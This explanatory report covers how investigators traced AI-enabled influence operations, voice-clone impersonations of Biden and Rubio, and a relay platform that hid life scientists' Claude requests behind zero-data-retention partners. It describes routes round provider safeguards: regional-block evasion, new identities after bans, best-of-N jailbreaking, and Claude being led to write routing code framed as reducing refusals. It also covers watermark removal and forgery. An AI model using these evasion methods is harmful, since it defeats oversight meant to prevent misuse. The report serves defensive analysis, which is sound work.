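| Operators forged documents from a US county court to get a social media post or account removed | Nothing | Whether it happened at all |

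A public trace is good evidence for a claim if, were the claim false, the trace would probably not exist or the user would probably not know about it. The hashtag is strong evidence because almost nobody had seen it, so the user probably learned of it from someone involved. The false obituaries are weaker evidence, because Voice of America's Chinese service had described them in October 2023 and anyone could have read about them. The restriction on Hui Bo's account is weaker still. X restricts accounts for many reasons, and an official who noticed the restriction could have claimed credit for it.

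One X account connected the campaign against Takaichi to the older ones. In January 2025 it posted nine replies attacking "Teacher Li", a well-known Chinese dissident, and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it used the hashtag against Takaichi in five tweets. The user's reports had mentioned operations against all three targets. The user also described a website that published dissidents' personal details. Its name matched the logo of a site OpenAI had exposed in 2024 as part of Spamouflage, a long-running influence operation that Meta had attributed to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

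### What rests on the reports alone

The claims about scale are much harder to check. According to one report, the user's own province had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of accounts, more than 100 tactics, and posts on over 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI concludes that the operations employed at least hundreds of people across China. The published evidence does not show that every province has a team of 300, so it does not support multiplying that figure by mainland China's 31 provinces and equivalent regions to get a total of more than 9,000 operators.

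The user also claimed that teams in the province had experimented on their own machines with AI models, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. An account that posted five cartoons of Takaichi on Pixiv labelled four of them as AI-generated. This fits the claim that the operators had other models, but it doesn't show which ones.

The unflattering figures are probably more reliable, because an official who wanted to impress a superior would be unlikely to invent them. According to one update, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. These figures agree with what OpenAI saw. By late November, no video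 on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

Low view counts don't show that dissidents were unharmed, however. The user described putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives. The user also described operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that the dissident's public statements were illegal. Some reports claimed that targets had posted less or stopped altogether. A search of social media can't confirm these claims, but the targets might be able to. OpenAI warns against taking the claims lightly, although Teacher Li's and Hui Bo's accounts were both still active at the end of November.

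### Dark Clark's reports to a superior

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America that it calls "Dark Clark". The operators, who wrote mostly in Russian, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. Matching ChatGPT's output to public posts would therefore have missed much of the operation.

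OpenAI found the Social Research Center through the operators' reports. The centre claimed to research the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, and its supposed head, "Mia Clark", did not exist. The reports discussed pay scales and hiring and firing decisions. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI took these details as a sign that the operators controlled the centre, rather than merely working for it or watching it. This inference is reasonable because an outsider would have little reason to set a researcher's wages.

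OpenAI's evidence suggests that the centre's employees in Latin America did their research in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research. A reader who checked the articles for plagiarism or AI-written text might have found nothing wrong. The deception was about who ran the centre, which the operators had discussed in their reports.

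### Why OpenAI gave Dark Clark a Category Five rating

Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has rated Category Five on the Breakout Scale. The main evidence is a story that began in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from a fake address in the name of a regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Many Poles revile Bandera because his movement killed Poles and Jews. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs.

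The later steps are public. NPR reports that the Peruvian outlet *Extra* covered one such event at a school, and a Polish news report then picked it up. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera. A politician's response fits Category Five.

But the articles show only that an event took place and that people reacted to it, not who arranged it. This matters because OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. The schools could probably settle the question, since they would have received the email. Still, a false invitation is a better explanation than most for why a school in Peru would celebrate Bandera.

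OpenAI had evidence beyond the operators' own reports for some of their other work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. In May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water supply to La Paz. The government denied the claim. In Ecuador, fact-checkers had to address a TikTok video claiming that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

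Denials and fact-checks show that a false story reached someone who thought it worth answering, but not how many people believed it. A government may answer a rumour about the water supply before it has spread far, because panic would be harmful. The Category Five rating is likewise based on one politician's response, not a count of readers.

### Iranian articles under seven false names

In the same report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", that left much more text in public. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets had published or republished almost 100 articles under the false names. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, shortly before OpenAI exposed the operation.

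The Iranian operators also drafted internal reports with ChatGPT, but investigators relied less on those reports. Each article carried a byline that anyone could search for, and OpenAI had seen the operators working on articles and pitches. Once OpenAI knew a journalist was invented, it could search for everything published under that name.

OpenAI rated the operation Category Four, for mainstream media coverage. Some of the outlets had large audiences, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The outlets varied in how carefully they checked what they published. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors. Another persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and post without staff reviewing it first.

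The operators' social media comments in English and Persian attracted even less attention. OpenAI judged that the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm running influence campaigns for clients, but it could not identify the firm and did not name a client.

### From promotional posts to a website

The International Burke Institute case began with AI-generated social media posts, not an internal document. OpenAI investigators followed the posts to the supposed think tank's website, which contained copied articles. The posts alone would have looked like clumsy advertising for a real institution.

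Many details on the website could be checked. It credited a paper on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry and used her real photograph. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The site also published its own "sovereignty index", which portrayed Russia favourably, and polemical reports on France, Germany and the European Union.

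One of the ChatGPT users had made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. This led investigators to channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, which typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, while the institute's official accounts had few. If OpenAI had looked only at posts bearing the institute's name, it would have missed most of the audience.

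It is less clear who ran the institute. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The Russian users might have created the institute, worked for its owners, or promoted it for someone else. In a statement reported by The Jerusalem Post, the institute denied links to foreign information operations and said it chose Tel Aviv deliberately. The denial leaves the copied articles unexplained, though copying alone doesn't prove that a foreign government is involved.

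### Two readings of a false claim of credit

Dark Clark's reports leave a similar question open. The operators claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Researchers had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. If the operators' claims were true, they probably belonged to Politology or worked with it, but they may have been a separate group falsely taking credit for its work.

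The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. This fits both readings, since people who work for a network and people who compete with it for money may both want to know what outsiders have discovered about it. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any Russian agency and could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both sets of activity.

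A report to a superior is strong evidence that its author works in an organisation and answers to someone there. Its incidental details, such as a wage or a hashtag, are usually reliable because the author gains nothing by inventing them. Claims of success need evidence from outside the report, because the author's standing may depend on them. The author may also leave out the organisation's name, because the superior already knows it.

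### Careless operators and necessary paperwork

Detecting campaigns this way seems to depend on operators being careless. The Chinese user showed an American company a report on secret work two weeks after that company's model had refused to help with the work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian operators' attempt to save themselves work with AI helped get them caught. A more disciplined operator would write the reports by hand, and OpenAI's publications give operators good reason to do so.

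Large organisations need reports to pay staff, assign targets and justify budgets, and people often use AI to write them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts used to work on posts about American data centres and to write and edit work reports. Those work reports revealed how the group thought about its own security. The Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT for wage deductions and daily reports on their victims.

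Discipline is also harder to maintain in a larger organisation. Suppose each member of staff independently has a 1% chance each year of pasting a revealing report into a foreign company's model. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for a unit of 300 and 5% for a team of five. The 1% is invented, and colleagues' habits are not independent, since one strict manager could change them all. But the calculation shows why this kind of evidence should turn up more often for large bureaucracies than for small, careful teams.

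The argument from paperwork is incomplete, because an organisation that needs reports can write them without ChatGPT. The scammers in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate conversations they could not otherwise have had, and giving it up would have cost them money. The Chinese user wanted better prose in a report for other Chinese officials. According to the same reports, the operations already used AI, mostly on their own machines, for internal documentation among other things, so this user would have lost very little by giving up ChatGPT.

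A provider also has to notice the report. This may be easier than noticing a propaganda post, because a report on harassing dissidents with fake accounts describes the deception openly, while a comment about electricity prices could come from anyone. A vaguer report on "engagement with regional media" would be harder to recognize, because it could come from any public relations firm.

Operators' paperwork may also reach investigators without passing through ChatGPT. In February 2026 the journalism network Forbidden Stories and its partners used leaked internal documents to report that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. Lautman reports that in July INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. The invoices concerned a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic,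 and the researchers did not establish whether his accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

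## Cloned voices delivered by telephone and Signal

Voice cloning software can now imitate a particular person's speech, and people have used it to impersonate politicians by telephone and on encrypted apps. A spoken message leaves no text for investigators to search, and no audio unless someone records it.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would use it up. Investigators identified the person behind the call within weeks. In mid-2025, someone imitating Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, left voice messages on the encrypted app Signal. Public accounts describe the person behind those messages only as an "unknown actor".

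### How Steve Kramer arranged the robocall

In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, reconstructed the operation from emails, texts and interviews. According to the order, the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans, at 8:57 on the morning before the calls. The magician used the website of ElevenLabs, whose software reads text aloud in a chosen voice, and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid him $150.

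The day before he sent the script, Kramer had asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to arrange a robocall for Sunday night. He later supplied the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters, and the firm placed 9,581 calls. He also chose a false number for the calls to display, which belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was leading a campaign to get voters to write in Biden. He had found the number in public campaign finance records.

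The false number made the calls more convincing but also helped expose them, because confused voters began phoning the former chair at about 6:17 that evening, while the calls were still going out. The former chair reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

### How analysts linked the recording to ElevenLabs

Bloomberg got a copy of the recording from that office and ran it through ElevenLabs' classifier, a public tool that estimates the likelihood that the company's software made a clip. The result was 2% (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, 2024).

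Pindrop, which sells protection against voice fraud, had more success. Its researchers removed background noise and silence, cut the remaining audio into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. They reported a 99% likelihood that the speech came from ElevenLabs or, as NBC New York noted, from a system "using similar components". When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned copy through ElevenLabs' classifier, the result rose from 2% to 84%.

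The 84% figure is not independent of Pindrop's finding, because Pindrop prepared the copy. But Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, also analysed the call and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made it. The magician later confirmed to NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs. The FCC cites Pindrop and that interview, rather than records from ElevenLabs, to link the call to the company's software.

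An unnamed source told Bloomberg that ElevenLabs had suspended the account that made the recording. The source did not explain how the company found the account, and ElevenLabs would not discuss the case publicly. It may have found the account without analysing the audio. Pindrop concluded that somebody had typed the words for the software to read, so ElevenLabs could have searched any stored requests for the script, much as OpenAI matched propaganda to public posts. ElevenLabs also required a credit card for voice cloning, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether it gave payment details to the authorities.

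ElevenLabs suspended the account days after the calls. To stop the recording earlier, it would have had to judge the script without knowing about the phone list. At the time, it allowed clones of politicians if listeners could tell they were hearing a parody, and a fake Biden exclaiming "What a bunch of malarkey" could easily look like one.

### How carriers traced the calls

A telephone call often crosses several companies' networks, and each company normally keeps a record of which company passed it the call. Investigators can start with the recipient's carrier and ask each company in turn where the call came from. A false caller ID doesn't change those records.

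In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group coordinates these searches. It found that Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle some of the New Hampshire calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment, and that Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer.

Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the call because the number was false. But the FCC cites a response from Life, dated 7 February, as evidence of Kramer's role. That was more than two weeks before the magician spoke to the press and before Kramer admitted responsibility on 26 February. Investigators would therefore have traced the call to Kramer through the carriers' records even if nobody had identified the software that made the voice. ElevenLabs' records would probably have led them first to the magician, who might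 not have known how Kramer planned to use the recording.

### Fines, a trial and a civil judgment

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for cloning Biden's voice, so he could have faced the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the case was serious. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly. In a separate ruling in February 2024, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated voices.

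The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the state had held in defiance of the national party, was only a straw poll. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

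Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, also sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo, but not ElevenLabs. The League's *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025) announced a settlement with Voice Broadcasting and Life in May 2025. Lingo settled too, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025).

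Kramer did not appear in court, and on 21 November 2025 the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire approved a default judgment against him (*Order*, 2025). The judgment required him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct nationwide. The League's legal director called it a "critical precedent", but nobody had argued Kramer's side, so other courts may not give it much weight. According to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025), Kramer refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

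### The Rubio impersonation

The State Department warned all US embassies and consulates in a cable on 3 July 2025 that someone was impersonating Rubio. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the cable's main findings. Someone had created a Signal account in mid-June with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov", which looks like an official email address. The account contacted at least five people, namely three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text inviting them to talk there.

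The cable did not identify the recipients, according to Fortune (2025), and the department was still investigating. Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025) also describes the voice as artificially generated. These accounts don't name a voice tool and rely on the department for the claim that AI was involved. Without a recording, outsiders can't tell a cloned voice from a good human impression.

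In May 2025, before the account was created, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior officials since April with texts and AI-generated voice messages. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), which the FBI published in December, traces such activity back to at least 2023. The impersonators usually start with an ordinary text message and almost immediately suggest moving to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There they may ask for a code that gives them access to the victim's contacts, a copy of a passport, a bank transfer or an introduction to someone else. This pattern resembles the Rubio case, but the December warning doesn't identify the people responsible or the voice tools they used.

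### What moving to Signal removes

| Evidence | Biden robocall | Rubio messages |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Played to thousands of people, and journalists obtained a copy | Left for at least two people, with no copy in the published accounts |
| Outside testing | Pindrop published a result within days | No published result |
| Delivery records | Carriers' records led to Kramer | Signal keeps almost none |

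Signal's design directly removes only the delivery records. In its published replies to subpoenas, Signal could provide little more than the dates an account was created and last connected to the service. Investigators cannot trace a message from company to company as they traced the robocall.

Encryption doesn't stop a recipient from saving a voicemail and giving it to investigators. The audio might be easier to test than the robocall, because internet voice messages usually preserve more of a voice's frequency range than ordinary telephone calls do. But a foreign minister has good reasons not to give a private message to the press, so a company like Pindrop may never get the audio to test.

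The approach may also leave evidence outside Signal. A Signal account requires a phone number, and a text message sent over the ordinary mobile network passes through carriers. Investigators who obtain the number used for the account or the text can ask a phone company about it, though a prepaid or stolen number may not reveal who used it.

### How a provenance mark works

A recording is easier to trace if the company that made it has added a provenance mark. One kind is signed metadata, a note attached to the file with a digital signature that others can verify. Signed metadata would not have helped with the robocall, because a telephone line carries only the sound, not the file. Another kind is a watermark, a faint signal in the sound itself.

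A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave. In a simple watermarking scheme, the company uses a secret key to generate a random-looking sequence of +1s and −1s, one for each sample, and adds it to the recording at very low volume:

yᵢ = xᵢ + αwᵢ

Here xᵢ is the original sample, wᵢ is the matching number in the secret sequence, and α is the strength of the mark. To read the mark, a program with the same key multiplies each sample by wᵢ and takes the average over all *n* samples:

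c = (1/n) Σ yᵢwᵢ = α + (1/n) Σ xᵢwᵢ

The first term is α because wᵢ² is always 1. The second term is close to zero because the speech is unrelated to the secret sequence. Its typical size is about σ/√n, where σ measures how loud the speech is. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second gives 160,000 samples, so √n is 400. If the mark has 1% of the speech's strength, the first term is four times the typical size of the second (0.01 × 400). Newer systems often train neural networks to hide and read the mark, but the mark must still be too faint to hear and strong enough to detect.

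An ordinary telephone call would weaken the watermark in this example. The call carries only 8,000 samples a second, which removes about half of the mark and reduces the ratio from 4 to about 2.8. Compression then discards details that listeners barely notice, and a watermark consists of such details. If compression halved the remaining mark's strength, the ratio would fall to about 1.4, too low to distinguish marked audio reliably from unmarked audio. Playing the call through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds noise and echo, and may shift the timing so that the samples no longer line up with the sequence.

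Better schemes can survive some of this damage, but probably not all of it. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine schemes against 22 types of distortion, including re-recording, and none withstood them all.

A missing watermark doesn't show that a recording is genuine. The watermark may not have survived the phone line, or the speaker may have used a tool that never adds one. Someone who runs an open-weight voice model may be able to remove the watermarking step. Finding a watermark is much more informative, because it points to a company that may be able to look up the account that made the recording. However, a forger could try to add a watermark to a real recording to discredit it.

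The company also has to decide who may check for its watermark. If only the company can, a journalist with a suspicious recording must ask it for help, but a public tool would let a forger keep altering a clip until the watermark is no longer detected. Google chose fairly broad access in December 2025, when it began letting users of its Gemini app check whether a video's visuals or audio contain its SynthID watermark. That check detects only Google's watermark, so it would miss a voice made with ElevenLabs.

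### How far to trust audio classifiers

A classifier checks audio for traces that speech software leaves by accident, such as unnatural transitions between sounds, so it can be used on audio from companies that don't add watermarks. But the traces can change with each new model, and telephone compression can damage them. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel acknowledged in 2024 that the company's classifier could recognise its audio only from the original file, which most people who receive a suspicious call don't have.

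When PolitiFact tested detectors on the robocall in March 2024, it found other free tools, including AI or Not and the University at Buffalo's DeepFake-O-Meter. Computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian told PolitiFact he could not recommend any audio detector.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025), a larger test, evaluated detectors on real and fake media that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source audio detectors had an AUC (the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine clip) 48% lower than on earlier test sets. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

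A low classifier score should therefore carry little weight when the clip comes from a phone call. Bloomberg's 2% result was for a recording that ElevenLabs' software had made.

### What the official loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that year. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The report classifies a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. The count would therefore include someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" even if the scammers used no AI, and it could miss someone fooled by a perfect voice clone who never thought to mention AI.

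The FBI's report has no separate total for cloned voices. The closest figure is just over $5 million for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. The FBI says these scams use voice cloning but doesn't explain how it established that each caller used AI. Its $30 million figure for AI-related business email fraud combines written messages with cloned voices.

The report's AI breakdown includes only 260 of the 32,424 complaints about government impersonation and about $7 million of the $798 million in losses, less than 1% of each. These figures may undercount even the complaints that mention AI, because the breakdown by type of crime accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 such complaints.

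The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before (FTC, 2026). This total covers impostors of every kind, whether or not they used AI. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of text messages demanding unpaid road tolls, which need no cloned voice. The FTC and FBI totals can't simply be added together, since a victim may report the same loss to both agencies.

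Neither agency's loss figures would include the harm Kramer tried to cause, because his robocall asked voters to stay home and did not ask them for money.

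## A relay service that hid its users' requests behind zero data retention

Signal could give investigators little information about the Rubio impersonator because it stores almost no data about its users. Some model providers offer business customers a narrower form of this protection, called zero data retention (ZDR). In 2026, Anthropic found a platform for life scientists that used a ZDR arrangement to hide what its dozens of users were asking Claude.

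The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent their requests through infrastructure in the United States, which got around Anthropic's regional blocks. It also sent them through a service with zero data retention, which hid their content. Anthropic does not name the countries, the institutions, the platform or the service.

### How the platform came to light

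The investigation began with the grant application that Anthropic's biological classifier blocked in May 2026. Anthropic reports that the request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests that it arrived another way. On the usual route, the classifier could still have blocked the request, and Anthropic could still have kept a copy of the flagged text.

One grant application could not have shown who else used the platform. Much of that evidence seems to have come from the platform's developers, who used Claude for their own work through grey-market resellers and accounts with invented owners. In this traffic, which ran outside the ZDR channel, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to the classifier's blocks. The dating studio's programming work similarly revealed more about it than its chats did. The developers would have been much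 harder to find if they had also sent their own requests through the ZDR service.

### After the ban

Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through zero-data-retention partners.

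The platform had already been sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the developers changed it to send sensitive requests straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the change as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

Anthropic could follow these changes because the operator had moved to consumer subscriptions, for which Anthropic stores conversations. But banning those subscriptions would not have stopped the scientists, because the platform sent their requests through a ZDR partner, under that partner's contract with Anthropic. To cut them off, Anthropic would have needed the partner to identify the platform's requests in its own traffic, or would have had to suspend the partner, which may have had many lawful customers. Anthropic does not report whether it tried either.

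The scientists may also have had less privacy than they expected, because zero data retention applies only to the provider. Anthropic found that relay operators often save their users' conversations without permission and some sell them to companies trying to copy Claude. It does not accuse this platform of doing so.

### What ZDR removes and what it leaves

Under zero data retention, a provider still has usage metadata, and Anthropic also has the results of its safety classifiers. If Anthropic flags a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. Zero data retention does not cover some features because they cannot work without storage. For example, when customers submit a batch of requests for later processing, Anthropic keeps the batch for 29 days.

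Zero data retention mainly affects review after the model answers, not checks made while it is answering. This matters more for some of the earlier investigations than for others.

| Task | Possible under ZDR? |
|---|---|
| Block a request that is alarming by itself | Yes, while answering it |
| Notice that one account keeps triggering a classifier | Yes, from the stored results |
| Link accounts that share a card or a network address | Yes, from usage metadata |
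| Find the account behind a captured API key, as with AkiraBot | Yes |
| Match public posts to a model's outputs, as with Fish Food | Only for text that the provider flagged and kept |
| Compare a refused plan with a later status report, as in the campaign against Takaichi | Only if the provider flagged both |
| Work out what a relay's many users are doing | Mostly no |

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking" as an example of an attack that is visible only across requests. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Even if a filter has a 99.5% chance of stopping each variation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

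Stored text matters more when nothing triggers a classifier. In this case, if the failed attempts trigger one, hundreds of classifier results accumulate on one account, and Anthropic keeps those results even under zero data retention. Anthropic's other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, are better arguments for storing text, since an operator can divide either into tasks that look routine.

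### The written rules

All five large companies that sell access to advanced models let some customers avoid having their data stored, but on different terms. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its rules for Bedrock, the service through which it resells other companies' models, in *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Company and date | What it keeps by default | Who can avoid storage | Main exceptions |
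|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Abuse logs that may contain text, for up to 30 days | API customers it approves | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse; flagged text of customers it places under "Safety Retention" |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Text for 30 days on the setting it calls "standard" | API customers it approves | Flagged text, for up to two years; all text on its strongest models, for at least 30 days |
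| Google Cloud, September 2025, and Google Cloud, August 2026 | Prompts of customers on its standard terms who do not pay by invoice | Customers who pay by invoice, and others on request | Storage may be unavoidable for "Advanced AI", which includes Claude Fable and Mythos |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Flagged samples, for human review | Approved customers | Automated review may continue |
| AWS, November 2026 | Depends on the model; nothing for Claude models older than Fable 5 | Approved accounts, for models that normally require storage | Flagged text from most OpenAI models and all text from Claude Fable, for up to 30 days |

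The defaults are less clear than they appear in the table. Anthropic writes that it does not retain conversation content by default except for its strongest models, yet "standard" in its settings means 30 days. Google may keep logs longer than any of the others, for up to 90 days according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, points out that Microsoft once gave a 30-day limit for stored prompts but has since removed the figure.

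Approval gives a provider some control over who gets ZDR, but the provider then relies heavily on the customers it approves. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. That is reasonable for a hospital whose users are its doctors. An intermediary that sells access to strangers has much less control over its users, and one that exists to evade a provider's rules won't enforce those rules.

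OpenAI's "Safety Retention" addresses part of this problem. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, keep the text its classifiers flag, and have people review it. It must first notify the customer in writing. An honest company with one dangerous user may welcome the notice, but a relay operator could move his users elsewhere before OpenAI stored anything.

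Anthropic applies a stricter rule to its Covered Models, which are capable enough to create elevated risks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated on 9 June 2026, and their successors of 31 August and 9 November. Anthropic requires all prompts and outputs from these models to be stored for at least 30 days, wherever a customer buys them. It has since made a temporary exception for eligible customers who use Fable in their own internal business applications. A relay serves outsiders, so this condition would exclude it if Anthropic could tell that it was a relay.

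The rule took effect after Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, and it would not have blocked the route that the scientists kept using. Customers with ZDR can still use Claude models outside the covered group under their existing terms, so a relay behind such a customer would lose access only to the strongest models and could still hide its users' ordinary requests.

### What a cloud reseller passes on

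Many companies buy models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of from the developer. The cloud company may then hold the prompts and outputs while the developer sees none of them. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models from its own cloud and does not make customers' prompts or outputs available to OpenAI, but Anthropic processes the data itself for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Google and AWS each offer Claude both ways, so knowing which cloud a customer uses isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic can see the text.

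Amazon changed its rules twice in 2026. In April, AWS stored no prompts or outputs and said it might share anonymised classifier statistics with a model's maker. Anthropic can learn from such statistics that misuse is happening, but not who is responsible. In June, Amazon made access to Fable 5 conditional on sending prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, AWS was keeping and reviewing prompts and outputs inside its own systems and sharing none of them with Anthropic.

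This arrangement preserves the evidence but splits it between providers. Suppose a relay has one account on Bedrock and another directly with Anthropic. AWS could review the text of requests from the first account and Anthropic the text from the second, but neither could search both. Each might see only a handful of requests that would look far more suspicious together. The two companies could still compare network addresses or payment details if their contracts and the law allowed it.

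The customer may have its own logs of the requests. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least the last 30 days of their logs. An honest customer could use them to help an investigation, but a relay operator who kept them would have little reason to hand them over.

### Why customers want ZDR

Businesses put material into these models that they may not be allowed to share. When Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about its retention rule, many in regulated industries said that only their own staff could review flagged text. Their examples included privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite its contracts.

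TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* describes reports that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, although it sells the model to others.

Stored text can also be stolen or demanded by a court. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. Very few of those users can have been involved in the dispute. A later breach or court order can't expose text that the provider never stored, a protection that no policy about staff access can guarantee.

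Anthropic's reply deals mainly with access by its own employees. By default, none of them can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires keeping it. These measures make casual snooping unlikely and limit how much a thief could take at once, but the text still exists for those 30 days.

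### Anthropic's case for retention and verified users

Anthropic's strongest argument for retention concerns biology, where the same request may come from someone developing a vaccine or someone developing a weapon, and it is often impossible to tell which from the wording. Anthropic therefore wants to know who the user is and what institution they belong to, and to keep enough text to notice misuse. It concludes that the most capable models should offer high-risk biological help only to users in trusted access programmes.

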